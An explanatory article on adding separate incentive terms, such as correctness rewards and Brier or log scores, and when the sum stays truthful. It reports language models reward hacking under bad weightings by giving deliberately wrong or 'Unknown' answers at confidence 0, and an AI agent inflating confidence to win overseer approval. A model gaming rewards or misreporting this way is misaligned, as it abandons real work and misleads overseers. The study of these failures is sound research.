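# Do separately designed incentive terms stay separate when summed in one agent?

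## What does it mean to add up incentive terms?

An incentive term is one component of an agent's total reward, meant to elicit one thing, such as a correct answer or an honest statement of how sure the agent is. Designers who want several things from the same agent tend to write one term for each and reward the agent with the sum. Economists do this with human subjects in laboratory experiments, and AI developers do it when training language models, where the reward is a number that a program computes. Each term may well reward honesty on its own. Any problem comes from adding the terms, because an agent that receives the total gains nothing by treating them separately.

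### One agent, two payments

A language model that answers trivia questions can give each answer with a number between 0 and 1, its confidence that the answer is right. Both are reports, meaning any answer, forecast, confidence or statement that earns the agent a reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model on this pair of reports with a reward that adds two terms. The correctness term is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The confidence term is minus the squared difference between the stated confidence and the correctness term. If the model is asked for the capital of Australia and answers "Canberra" with confidence 0.8, its reward is 1 − 0.04 = 0.96. If it answers "Sydney" with the same confidence, its reward is 0 − 0.64 = −0.64.

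The designer can make one term count for more than another by multiplying it by a weight. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, write the general form as w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ, with one weight w for each reward r. In the trivia example both weights are 1. Doubling the weight on confidence would raise the penalty for the Sydney answer to 1.28, which is more than a right answer could earn.

A payment is incentive-compatible, or truthful, if the agent does best under it by reporting what it believes. For the confidence, the truthful report is the model's own probability that its answer is right. For the answer, it is whichever answer the model considers likeliest to be right, and the correctness term alone is plainly truthful in this sense, since any other answer has a smaller chance of earning the 1. (It may seem odd to speak of probability here, because Canberra either is the capital or isn't.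 Damani and colleagues point out that a predictor with limited information or computation can still be unsure about a settled fact.)

But the answer also affects the confidence reward. Suppose the model gives its best answer a 60% chance of being correct. If it reports that answer and that confidence, its expected confidence reward is −0.24. If it instead answers "Atlantis" and states a confidence of 0, its confidence reward is 0, the maximum. This effect of one report on the expected reward for another is a cross-term, and choosing a report for the sake of that effect is cross-term manipulation. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this version confidence reward hacking. Answering "Atlantis" also gives up the chance at the correctness reward, so this example doesn't yet show that the manipulation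 increases the model's total expected reward.

### Scoring a probability

A scoring rule rewards a probability forecast according to what then happens. The idea comes from meteorology. Brier (1950), of the US Weather Bureau, complained in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* that forecasters could drift into "hedging" or "playing the system", because it is often easier to analyse how a forecast will affect one's score than to analyse the weather. Brier wanted a scheme that had no bad influence on the forecaster. He doubted that one existed in general, but thought one might exist for probability forecasts.

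A scoring rule is proper if forecasters maximise their expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report gives a lower expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the term to Winkler and Murphy in 1968 and the idea at least to Good in 1952. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit the first clear statement to McCarthy in 1956. They also warn that some papers treat a score as a reward to maximise, while most newer papers treat it as a penalty to minimise.

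Many sensible-looking rules are not proper. For example, one rule pays a forecaster 1 minus the absolute difference between the stated probability q and the outcome. If the forecaster believes the probability is p, the expected payment is (1 − p) + q(2p − 1), which is linear in q. A forecaster who is 60% sure therefore maximizes the expected payment by claiming certainty.

Squaring the gap fixes this. With scores as rewards, so that higher is better, the Brier score is −(1 − q)² if the event happens and −q² if it doesn't. It is the confidence term of the trivia model. A forecaster with belief p who reports q expects

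−p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q².

Multiply out, and the pq² pieces cancel to leave −p + 2pq − q². Add and subtract p², and this becomes

−p(1 − p) − (q − p)².

Only the last piece contains q. It is zero at q = p and negative everywhere else, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

The term p(1 − p) is the unavoidable loss that even an honest forecaster takes from being unsure. It is 0.25 for a coin flip, 0.09 at 90%, and zero at certainty, and it depends only on the event's probability p, so no choice of q changes it. The term (q − p)² is the extra loss from misreporting, which is very small when q is close to p. Shading a forecast by 0.05 adds 0.0025, while shading it by 0.2 adds 0.04, sixteen times as much. Overstating and understating by the same amount add the same loss.

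Brier's paper has a small example that shows both pieces, with observed frequencies in place of beliefs. It rained on 3 of 10 occasions. Brier's original scale counts the errors on both rain and no-rain, so every figure is double the ones above, and lower is better. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42, which is twice 0.3 × 0.7. Saying 20% every time would have given 0.44, and the extra 0.02 is twice 0.1². The real forecasts, which varied from one occasion to the next, scored 0.19. The forecaster could tell some of the wet occasions from the dry ones, so less uncertainty counted toward the score.

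The same split exists for proper scoring rules in general. Gneiting and Raftery call the best achievable expected score the generalized entropy, and they call the shortfall from a false report the divergence. Tan and colleagues call this shortfall the miscalibration penalty.

The log score, the other rule that matters here, is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so it is ln q if the event happens and ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. It too is strictly proper, because the expected score p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q) has slope p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is positive below q = p and negative above it. Unlike the Brier score, which never drops below −1, the log score has no lower bound. A forecast of 0.99 for an event that doesn't happen scores ln 0.01, about −4.6. A forecast of 0.9999 scores about −9.2, and a forecast of 1 scores minus infinity. Chun and Shachter (2012), in *Strictly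 Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, consider this a drawback of using the log score for contract payments and propose a bounded variant.

Multiplying a proper score by a positive weight, or adding a constant to it, leaves it proper. So if the score is an agent's only incentive term, its weight doesn't affect whether honest reporting is optimal. The weight matters only when there are other terms, because it determines how the agent trades the score off against them.

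### Training on a single number

A human forecaster can read the scoring rule and respond to it, but a language model can be trained without ever seeing it. In reinforcement learning, the model is the policy, the rule that turns a prompt into a probability distribution over outputs, and training aims to raise the average reward of those outputs. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, used a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, the program samples a group of outputs from the model, 16 in their case, and gives each output one number as its reward. It then computes each output's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Finally, it adjusts the model's parameters to make outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those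 with a negative advantage less likely. Training DeepSeek-R1-Zero took 10,400 of these steps. Suppose the trivia model produces four outputs, two right at confidence 0.8, one wrong at 0.8 and one wrong at 0.2. The rewards are 0.96, 0.96, −0.64 and −0.04, with an average of 0.31. The update strengthens the two right outputs and weakens the confident mistake much more than the hesitant one. It uses only the total rewards, so it doesn't depend on how much of each total came from correctness and how much from confidence.

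For a model trained this way, "the agent does best by reporting X" is shorthand for saying that outputs containing X get more reward on average than the alternatives, and that training is supposed to make those outputs more likely. The model doesn't have to plan anything or know that it has a reward. Incentives still matter, because the model can happen to produce a lie that gets more reward than the truth, and training can then reinforce it. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) puts the whole family of methods under one objective, the expected reward of whatever the policy produces, and that objective doesn't separately represent what the designer meant by each term.

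### Why not write one reward?

The update requires a single number, so a designer with several aims has to combine them. In principle, the designer could write one reward over whole outputs, with a value for every combination of right or wrong, sure or unsure, and readable or garbled. Adding separate terms is much less work. Each term can have its own checker, and the designer can add a new term when a fault turns up without revising the others.

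Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with two equally weighted reward terms, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning inside the required tags. The model learned to reason well, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For its successor, DeepSeek-R1, they added a third term, the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. They kept this term because it made the reasoning easier to read, even though it made the model slightly worse at the tasks.

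The confidence term in the trivia example was also added to fix a problem. Damani and colleagues observe that a correctness reward encourages confident guessing, because it rewards a lucky guess as much as real knowledge and penalises "I don't know" as much as a wrong answer. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of training runs on one or a few graphics processors, reports a similar problem with a search agent. Without rewards for behaviour, the agent made too many tool calls, and Verma's eventual reward had five components.

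Liu and colleagues describe the usual approach to multiple rewards as summing them and running GRPO on the total. The weights in that sum are not always explicit, because a reward's range also affects how much it counts. In one of their experiments, which trains a model to call software tools, the format reward is 0 or 1 while the correctness reward runs from −3 to 3. Even with nominal weights of 1, a full swing in correctness changes the total six times as much as a full swing in format.

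A designer who adds incentive terms together cannot make the reward for one behavior depend on another. For example, a plain sum cannot reward honest confidence only when the answer was a real attempt.

### The question

Gneiting and Raftery remark that a finite sum of proper scoring rules is itself proper. Their sum scores one forecast of one event in several ways, so if the honest forecast is best under each rule, it is also best under the total. This doesn't settle the question for the trivia model, because each term there rewards a different report, and the answer determines which event the confidence is about.

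Experimental economics has a definition that fits this case. In *Incentive Compatible Experiments*, Healy treats a subject's several choices as one message, a vector. The experiment is incentive-compatible if, whatever the subject's preferences, the subject strictly prefers what the true vector earns to what any other vector would.

"Any other vector" is a demanding condition because it includes changes to several reports at once. The earlier model that is 60% sure has an expected confidence payment of −0.24. If it switches to the absurd answer and leaves its confidence at 0.6, that payment falls to −0.36. If it keeps the good answer and drops its confidence to 0, the payment falls to −0.6. But if it makes both changes, the payment rises to 0. A designer who tests one report at a time, with the other held at its true value, will never find this combination. The stated confidence in the combination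 is honest, since the model gives "Atlantis" no chance of being right, so all of the distortion is in the answer.

Let t₁, …, tₙ be the agent's true reports, and let Sᵢ be the term that rewards report i, with a positive weight wᵢ. Suppose each term is truthful for its own report, meaning that tᵢ maximizes the expected value of Sᵢ when the other reports are true. Is (t₁, …, tₙ) still the best choice for an agent whose total reward is w₁S₁ + … + wₙSₙ?

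## When does a sum of truthful payments stay truthful?

The true reports are still the best choice if the terms are separate in a strict sense, and the proof takes only a few lines. Suppose the payment Sᵢ depends only on report rᵢ and on an event ωᵢ that no other report affects. Suppose also that the agent can choose each report freely and wants the highest expected total. That total is

E[w₁S₁(r₁, ω₁) + … + wₙSₙ(rₙ, ωₙ)] = w₁E[S₁(r₁, ω₁)] + … + wₙE[Sₙ(rₙ, ωₙ)].

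Each piece on the right contains one report. If the agent replaces rᵢ with the true report tᵢ, piece i can't fall, because Sᵢ is truthful and wᵢ is positive, and the other pieces don't change. By replacing every report in turn, we see that the agent earns at least as much from the true vector as from any other. If each payment is strictly truthful, correcting any false report raises the total, so the true vector is the only best choice.

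This holds for any positive weights. A designer could pay a cent for one report and a thousand dollars for another without making a lie worthwhile. Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, prove the same result for forecasts of statistical quantities such as means and quantiles, again with any positive weights.

The events can also be dependent. Rain in one town makes rain in the next town more likely, but a forecaster paid separately for each town should still report an honest probability for each, because expected values add even when the events are related.

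### The five conditions

The proof relies on five conditions, the last of which matters only for trained agents.

- (a) Each payment depends on its own report only. This fails if a program grades a model's second answer by whether it agrees with the first.
- (b) No report influences the event that settles another payment. This fails in the trivia example, where answering "Atlantis" makes it certain that the answer is wrong.
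- (c) The reports share no effort or constraint. This fails if two explanations have to fit within one word limit.
- (d) The agent values the total linearly, so only its expected value matters. This fails for a subject who dislikes risk and bets on opposite outcomes in two tasks.
- (e) Training optimises the stated sum. This fails if the algorithm rescales the rewards by an amount that depends on the outputs it happened to sample.

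Condition (d) is stronger than it has to be. Azrieli, Chambers and Healy (2014), in *Incentives in Experiments*, show that paying subjects for every decision is truthful if they prefer the bundle of their true favourites to any other bundle they could have chosen. They call this condition "no complementarities at the top". Violations include wealth effects and hedging. Truthfulness can also fail when auctions are combined. In a second-price auction for a single item, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so it is best to bid one's true value. But *Smoothness for Simultaneous Composition of Mechanisms with Admission* (2015) notes that bidders in several separate auctions have to strategise to avoid buying too many items. Someone who needs one bicycle and bids honestly in two auctions may end up paying for two.

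The result also assumes that each report has a truthful payment of its own, but some quantities, such as Fissler and Ziegel's example of the variance, have no such payment. A designer might try paying for a forecast r₁ of the mean with −(r₁ − y)², where y is the outcome, and for a forecast r₂ of the variance with −(r₂ − (y − r₁)²)². The second payment is truthful as long as r₁ is the true mean. Suppose an insurance claim will cost 2 million with probability 10% and nothing otherwise, so the mean is 0.2 million. If the agent reports a mean of 1 million, the squared gap (y − r₁)² will be 1 whatever happens, and the agent can forecast it perfectly. The agent maximizes the expected sum of the two payments by reporting a mean of about 0.67 million. Fissler and Ziegel avoid this by eliciting the mean of y and the mean of y², which have truthful payments of their own. The designer can then compute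 the variance from the two reports.

### Truthful schemes that don't separate

These conditions are sufficient, but a scheme can break them and still be truthful. Take forecasts r₁ and r₂ of two yes-or-no events with outcomes y₁ and y₂, and add the product (r₁ − y₁)(r₂ − y₂) to the two Brier scores. If the agent believes the events have probabilities p and q, its misreports are a = r₁ − p and b = r₂ − q. Apart from a constant, the expected total is −a² − b² + ab, which is negative unless both misreports are zero. Honest reports therefore still maximize the expected payment, even though the payment can't be split into one part for each report. Fissler and Ziegel note that many such schemes exist for means, but they prove that, under mild assumptions, every strictly truthful joint score for a set of different quantiles is a sum of separate scores.

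Social choice theorists have studied a similar question about group decisions with several components, such as where to build a stadium and what kind of school to open. A voter's preferences are separable if their ranking of the options for one component, such as the stadium sites, doesn't depend on what is chosen for the others. *Separable Preferences, Strategyproofness, and Decomposability* (Le Breton and Sen, 1999) proves that if voters can have a wide enough range of separable preferences, any rule that never rewards misreporting must decide each component separately. *Decomposability and Strategy-proofness in Multidimensional Models* (Chatterji and Zeng, 2023) proves a similar result under a weaker form of separability.

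The result changes when money is allowed. *Separability and decomposition in mechanism design with transfers* (Mishra, Nath and Roy, 2017) considers a planner who picks the pair of options with the highest total value to two agents, after adding a bonus of 0.95 to the pair (a₁, a₂) and 1 to the pair (b₁, b₂). When both agents' values are all close to zero, the planner picks (b₁, b₂). If one agent's value for a₂ then rises to 0.1, the total for (a₁, a₂) rises to about 1.05 and the planner picks that pair instead, so a change in value for the second component changes the choice on the first. Suitable transfers still make truthful reporting best for both agents. The paper shows that decomposition holds again, apart from ties, if the planner must choose any package that every agent values most.

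A designer who finds a broken condition therefore still has to check whether it makes lying profitable.

### A first-order test

Let Eⱼ be the expected payment for report j, as a function of all the reports. If the agent moves report i slightly away from the truth, the expected total changes at the rate

w₁ ∂E₁/∂rᵢ + … + wₙ ∂Eₙ/∂rᵢ.

At the true reports, term i contributes zero to this rate, because the true report maximizes that term's payment. This assumes that the payment is smooth and that the true report isn't at the edge of the allowed range. Truthful reporting can therefore be best only if the other terms' contributions cancel, which means the sum of wⱼ ∂Eⱼ/∂rᵢ over all j ≠ i must be zero for every i.

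Lovén and Tarkoma's *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) derives this condition for a proper score combined with one other payment, and credits its core to Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011). Under this condition, even a very small cross-term can make some misreport profitable, because a tiny misreport lowers the score in proportion to the square of its size but raises the other payment in proportion to its size. Increasing the weight on the score shrinks the most profitable misreport but never eliminates it.

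It is tempting to check instead whether the reports interact, using the mixed second derivative ∂²/∂r₁∂r₂ of the expected total. If that is zero everywhere, the best r₁ doesn't depend on r₂. But it can be independent of r₂ and still be false. Suppose the expected total, apart from constants, is

−(r₁ − p)² − (r₂ − q)² + 0.2r₁,

where the last piece is a bonus in the payment for the second report. That payment is still truthful for r₂, whatever r₁ is, and the mixed derivative is zero. Yet the slope in r₁ is −2(r₁ − p) + 0.2, which vanishes at r₁ = p + 0.1. The agent overstates its first forecast by 0.1.

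A scheme can also pass the first-order test and still reward lying. If the product from the earlier example is multiplied by 3, the expected total becomes −a² − b² + 3ab. All the slopes are zero at the truth, and misreporting only one event lowers the expected total. But an agent that believes both events have probability 0.5 expects to gain 0.04 by reporting 0.7 for both. To rule this out near the truth, the designer has to check how the expected total curves when several reports change together.

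Large deviations from the truth need a separate check. Lovén and Tarkoma study an AI agent that reports its confidence that an action will succeed. A Brier score rewards accurate reports, and an overseer approves the action if the report reaches a set level. In their example, the level is 0.7 and approval is worth 0.09 to the agent, in units of the score. An agent that believes the chance of success is 0.5 loses 0.04 in expected score by reporting 0.7, but gains 0.09 from approval. A slight change from 0.5 wouldn't affect approval, so the first-order test doesn't detect the problem. Every agent with a belief between 0.4 and 0.7 reports 0.7. An overseer who wants to approve exactly the actions with at least a 40% chance of success can still do so by setting the level at 0.7, but a report of 0.7 will mislead anyone who reads it as a probability.

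### How large can the lie be?

Suppose report i is scored by a Brier term that has weight wᵢ and depends on no other report, and that another term, with weight wⱼ, changes by at most L per unit change in report i. A misreport of size d loses wᵢd² in expectation from the Brier term and gains at most wⱼLd from the other term. It can do at least as well as the truthful report only if wⱼLd ≥ wᵢd², so the best report lies within wⱼL/wᵢ of the truth.

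The actual limit is half that. When an agent's misreport has size d, increasing it slightly loses the agent 2wᵢd per unit and gains it at most wⱼL per unit, so an agent that has gone beyond wⱼL/(2wᵢ) does better by moving back toward the truth. In the example with the 0.2r₁ bonus, the weights are equal and L = 0.2, so the limit is 0.1, which is exactly how far the agent misreports. If several other terms depend on report i, their wⱼL values add up.

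Small cross-terms with bounded slopes cause small lies. Halving the weight on the other term halves the maximum lie and quarters the score the agent might give up for it. Small lies are also hard to detect. Lovén and Tarkoma calculate that the number of outcomes needed to spot an overstatement grows with the inverse square of its size, so detecting a lie one-tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many outcomes.

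The size of the lie also depends on the scoring rule. For small cross-terms, Lovén and Tarkoma find that the lie is approximately the weighted slope of the other payment divided by the curvature of the score. The Brier score has a curvature of 2 at every belief p. The log score's curvature is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at a belief of 0.5 and about 101 at 0.99. An agent that is almost certain will therefore distort its forecast much less under the log score than under the Brier score. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) find a similar bound for forecasts that change the event they describe. Their bound is the forecast's influence times the steepness of the score, divided by the curvature.

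If the other payment can jump, no finite L exists, but the size of the jump still limits the lie. Let J be the largest total change in the other payment. A lie of size d can raise the agent's total payment only if wᵢd² ≤ wⱼJ, so d is at most the square root of wⱼJ/wᵢ. In the approval example, J is 0.09 and the largest lie is 0.3. If J were only 0.01, the lie could still be as large as 0.1.

Boutilier derives a similar square-root bound for experts with a stake in the decision that their forecast informs. For example, a weather forecaster whose relative owns a banquet hall might give a forecast to a mayor who is choosing between the hall and the park. If the mayor knows what each decision is worth to the forecaster, the mayor can restore the incentive to be honest by subtracting that value from a proper score. Boutilier proves that every truthful payment in this setting has this form. If the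 mayor has only an estimate of the value, the possible error in that estimate replaces J in the bound.

Weights matter once separation fails, but changing them can't always solve the problem. Suppose each of two Brier payments includes a bonus of 0.2 times the other report. With equal weights, the agent overstates both reports by 0.1. If the designer raises the first weight tenfold, the overstatement in the first report shrinks to 0.01. But the first payment contains the bonus for the second report, which also grows tenfold, so the agent raises the second report to 1.

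The weight on the Brier term also matters in the trivia reward of Damani and colleagues. When the stated confidence is 0, a right answer earns 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a wrong one. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), on language models that use tools, tries a weight of 1/3 on the Brier term, so that a right answer earns at least 2/3 and a wrong one at most 0.

Reports that take only a few values work differently, because the agent can't adjust them slightly. If the truthful report pays more than every other option by some margin, a cross-term smaller than that margin doesn't change what the agent reports. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (2014) designs payments for yes-or-no reports with a margin large enough to offset whatever the reporter could gain elsewhere by lying.

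### Cross-terms that do no harm

A cross-term can also favour the behaviour the designer wants. Pęski and Stewart (*Nondistortionary belief elicitation*, 2025) ask when an experimenter can pay subjects for a belief about their own choice without distorting the choice. Suppose a subject answers a multiple-choice question and then states the probability r that the answer is right. The experimenter draws a random number z between 0 and 1. If r is at least z, the subject wins a prize only when the answer is right. Otherwise, the subject wins the prize with probability z. Under this rule, called the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism, subjects have the best chance of winning when they report r honestly.

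A subject who honestly reports a probability q of being right wins the prize with probability (1 + q²)/2. This is 68% for an answer with a 60% chance of being right and 50% for an absurd answer with no chance of being right. Condition (b) fails because the answer affects the payment for confidence, but the cross-term and the payment for correctness both favour the answer most likely to be right.

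Pęski and Stewart generalise this to questions that are "aligned" with the original payoff. For instance, an experimenter can always ask how much subjects expect to lose compared with the best choice in hindsight. They also find a case that depends on the weights, in which the experimenter asks subjects after a test how much better they expect to have done on the second half than on the first. Subjects could raise that difference by failing the first half on purpose. Suppose the experimenter pays for the test with probability α and for the belief otherwise, where a perfect test score earns R and the belief prize is R′. Then the belief question causes no distortion as long as αR ≥ (1 − α)R′, because each deliberate mistake costs at least as much as it can gain.

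For some other questions, the cross-term gives the subject a reason to accept a lower expected test score. In a simple example, a test asks the same question four times, with four options each time, and the experimenter then asks for the probability of getting at least one right. A subject who gives the best option a 30% chance would maximise the expected test score by choosing it every time. But choosing each option once guarantees one right answer, so the subject can truthfully report a probability of 1 and be sure of winning the belief prize. If R and R′ are both 1 and each payment is equally likely, this raises the expected total from about 0.42 to about 0.63.

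## Do rewards for correctness and for honest confidence stay separate?

They don't, although some weightings make the link harmless. The trivia model's confidence is its forecast of how likely its own answer is to be right, so by choosing an answer, the model also chooses the event it must forecast. Because "Atlantis" is wrong, giving that answer with a confidence of 0 earns the best possible confidence score. Whether it also earns a higher total than trying to answer correctly depends on how much the confidence score counts.

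### How much weight can confidence have?

Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer plus k times the Brier score. A right answer with confidence c earns 1 − k(1 − c)², and a wrong one earns −kc². The correctness term doesn't contain c, so the model still does best to state its true chance p of being right. Its expected Brier score is then −p(1 − p), and its expected total is

p − kp(1 − p) = (1 − k)p + kp².

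This is the expected reward for an answer when the model reports its confidence honestly. For the model to prefer its best answer, this reward has to rise with p. Its slope is 1 − k + 2kp, which is smallest at p = 0, where it equals 1 − k. The reward therefore rises everywhere if k is at most 1, but if k is larger, it first falls as p increases from 0.

If a model's best answer has a 40% chance of being right, the expected reward for giving it is 0.4² = 0.16 at k = 1 and −0.4 + 0.32 = −0.08 at k = 2. Answering "Atlantis" with confidence 0 earns 0 in both cases, so raising k from 1 to 2 makes a deliberately wrong answer more rewarding than the model's best one.

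For k above 1, the value climbs back to zero at p = 1 − 1/k, which is 50% for k = 2 and 90% for k = 10. Below that point, the sure error earns more reward. Raising k to get more honest confidence therefore gives the model a reason to abandon more questions. With no correctness reward, the model earns more by giving up on every question it isn't certain about.

Checking plausible mistakes wouldn't reveal the problem. At k = 2, an answer with a 40% chance of being right is worth −0.08 and one with a 30% chance is worth −0.12, so the better answer still earns more. The model gains only by giving an answer that can't be right. The graph of value against the chance of being right curves upward, so the value is always highest at one end of the available range, with either the model's best answer or one that is certain to be wrong.

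The log score has a more stubborn version of this problem. If the reward is 1 for a right answer plus k times the log score, an honest model expects

p + k[p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)].

At k = 1, an answer with a 40% chance of being correct has an expected reward of −0.27, and one with a 60% chance has −0.07. The answer breaks even with a sure error near p = 0.65. A smaller k lowers the break-even point but never to zero, because the slope of the expected reward, 1 + k ln(p/(1 − p)), goes to minus infinity as p approaches 0. This may hardly matter in practice, since at k = 0.1 the sure error has the higher expected reward only if the best answer has less than about one chance in 8,000 of being correct.

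### A condition for every reward of this kind

In July 2026, Tan and colleagues published a general condition for rewards that depend on whether an answer is right and on the model's stated confidence. They call such a reward non-hackable if it is proper and if an honest model's expected reward never falls as its chance of being right rises. They prove that the second requirement reduces to whether, as stated confidence approaches zero, a right answer receives at least as much reward as a wrong one.

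The proof uses what economists call an envelope argument. An honest model's expected reward is pf(p) + (1 − p)g(p). If p rises slightly, the model becomes more likely to receive f and less likely to receive g, which changes its expected reward at the rate f(p) − g(p). The model also raises its stated confidence to match, but this has no first-order effect because the old confidence already maximized its expected reward. The slope of the honest model's expected reward is therefore f(p) − g(p).

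Under any proper rule, f never falls and g never rises as the stated confidence c increases. The gap f − g is therefore smallest at c = 0, so it is enough to check that it isn't negative there. For the Brier reward, f(0) = 1 − k and g(0) = 0, which gives k ≤ 1 again. For the log reward, f goes to minus infinity as c approaches zero, so the gap becomes negative for every positive k.

Damani and colleagues had already proved a narrower theorem in July 2025, for a fixed correctness reward added to a proper score. Whatever answer the model gives, it maximises its expected reward by stating the answer's true chance of being right. Among answers given with honest confidence, the one most likely to be right has the highest expected reward. A model therefore can't gain by distorting both its answer and its confidence, since it could correct the confidence and then the answer without losing expected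 reward at either step. Damani and colleagues also prove that some correctness reward is large enough for this to hold whenever there is an upper limit on how much the score favours wrong answers. Tan and colleagues extend this to correctness rewards that vary with the stated confidence.

The question long predates language models. Tan and colleagues name Shuford, Albert and Massengill's *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures* (1966) as the closest forerunner. As they restate it, a respondent gives several possible answers with a confidence for each, and earns a constant bonus if the right answer is among them.

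An imaginary quiz also shows why these rewards are safe. A computer draws a threshold t between 0 and 1. If the stated confidence is at least t, the computer submits the answer, which scores 1 if right and −t/(1 − t) if wrong. Otherwise it withholds the answer, which scores 0. Submitting has an expected score of 0 when the chance of being right is exactly t, so an honest confidence makes the computer submit when the expected score is positive and withhold when it is negative. "Atlantis" can never score above 0. Tan and colleagues take the quiz's scoring from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, and prove that every non-hackable reward is a weighted combination of such quizzes, plus fixed rewards that are at least as high for right answers as for wrong ones. In the version that gives the Brier reward with k = 1, low thresholds are more likely than high ones.

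Under this condition, a designer can repair the log reward by setting a floor on confidence, because f then has to match g only at that floor. The lowest safe floor is 1/(1 + e^(1/k)), which is 0.27 at k = 1, too high to be very useful. Tan and colleagues used k = 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, which lowers the safe floor to 1/203, and they set their lowest confidence just above it, at 1/202. At their floor, a right answer earns exactly 0 and a wrong one about −0.001, so a serious attempt is never worse than a sure error. The same floor doesn't work with k = 1, because a right answer there would earn about −4.3.

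### Training with a safe reward

A proof about the best possible outputs doesn't guarantee that training will find them. Damani and colleagues tested the k = 1 reward on Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. The model wrote out its reasoning, gave an answer, discussed what might be wrong with it, and then stated a confidence. One training set had 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions to give the model good reason to be unsure. The other set had 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers.

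They compared this with training on correctness alone, and with an arrangement that has no cross-term. In that arrangement, one model trained on correctness gave the answers, and a second model of the same size learned to predict whether each answer was right. This classifier couldn't affect the answers, so it couldn't make its own predictions easier. The drawback is having to train and run two large models.

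The table shows accuracy and expected calibration error, which measures how far stated confidence is from actual accuracy, so zero is best. The error is the average gap between mean confidence and the share of right answers across ten groups of answers sorted by confidence, with larger groups given more weight. The HotpotQA test used 1,000 questions with both relevant paragraphs present.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Mathematics accuracy | Mathematics calibration error |
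|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 56.1% | 0.39 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 72.9% | 0.26 |
| Correctness only, with separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 72.9% | 0.10 |
| Correctness plus Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 72.7% | 0.10 |

The combined reward greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. The 0.9-point loss on HotpotQA is within the sampling error for 1,000 questions. Two other models, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen3-8B, also lost less than a point, although Qwen3-8B's calibration error fell only from 0.36 to 0.23.

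The comparison with the classifier is closer than the HotpotQA results alone suggest. On mathematics, the classifier was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. It gave a randomly chosen right answer more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 78% of the time, against 67% for the model trained with the combined reward. On HotpotQA, that model did better than the classifier, 69% to 66%. It was also better calibrated there, but when Damani and colleagues told it to skip its written discussion of uncertainty, its calibration error rose to 0.09, slightly worse than the classifier's 0.07. Joint training takes less computation than running two models and works about as well, but these results don't show that adding the rewards makes confidence more honest than keeping them separate.

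Both the combined reward and the classifier did much worse on new kinds of questions. After training on HotpotQA, the average calibration error on six other datasets was 0.21 with the combined reward and 0.24 with the classifier. The model trained on correctness alone had an error of 0.46, higher than the untrained model's 0.40.

Damani and colleagues also took a model that training had already made accurate and continued its training with the Brier score as the only reward. Its accuracy fell to zero. It gave empty or trivial answers with confidence 0 and had a perfect calibration error of 0.00. (Applying the same reward only to the text after the answer avoided the collapse.)

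### Training with hackable rewards

To see how often models exploit a bad weighting, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller model from the same family, on four sets of questions, each time with a different reward. BigMath and DeepMath are mathematics sets. For the "reduced" version of HotpotQA, they removed two paragraphs from every question. Both paragraphs were irrelevant in the easy group, one was relevant in the medium group, and both were relevant in the hard group, so there the model had to rely on what it already knew. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

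| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath | HotpotQA | Reduced, easy | Reduced, medium | Reduced, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 67.4 | 42.4 | 65.7 | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Correctness + Brier, k = 1 | 66.8 | 40.6 | 65.0 | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Correctness + Brier, k = 2 | 67.1 | 0.0 | 65.1 | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Correctness + log, k = 1 | 63.4 | 0.0 | 64.7 | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| Correctness + log, k ≈ 0.19 | 66.6 | 43.3 | 65.4 | 62.7 | 42.0 | 20.9 |
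| Brier only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The log score alone also reduced accuracy to almost zero everywhere. The small log weight, with its matching floor, did no visible harm on any set.

On the reduced HotpotQA questions, the models lost more right answers as difficulty increased, as the theory predicts. Compared with training on correctness alone, the Brier reward with k = 2 led to 16% fewer right answers on easy questions, 45% fewer on medium ones and 54% fewer on hard ones. The log reward with k = 1, which has a higher break-even point, led to 68%, 85% and 90% fewer. On BigMath, the same log reward led to smaller losses of 2% on easy problems, 7% on medium ones and 15% on hard ones. By the end of training, some of the models were answering "Unknown" with confidence 0.

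A developer who looked only at calibration could mistake this for success. Across all the reduced questions, the log reward with k = 1 gave a calibration error of 0.02, against 0.06 for the safe Brier reward. It also separated right from wrong answers far better, because nearly all the wrong ones had a confidence of 0. But its accuracy was 9.5%, against 41.7% for the Brier reward. Selective failures can be hard to notice even in the accuracy figures because, as Tan and colleagues point out, a model may abandon some questions while its overall accuracy is still rising.

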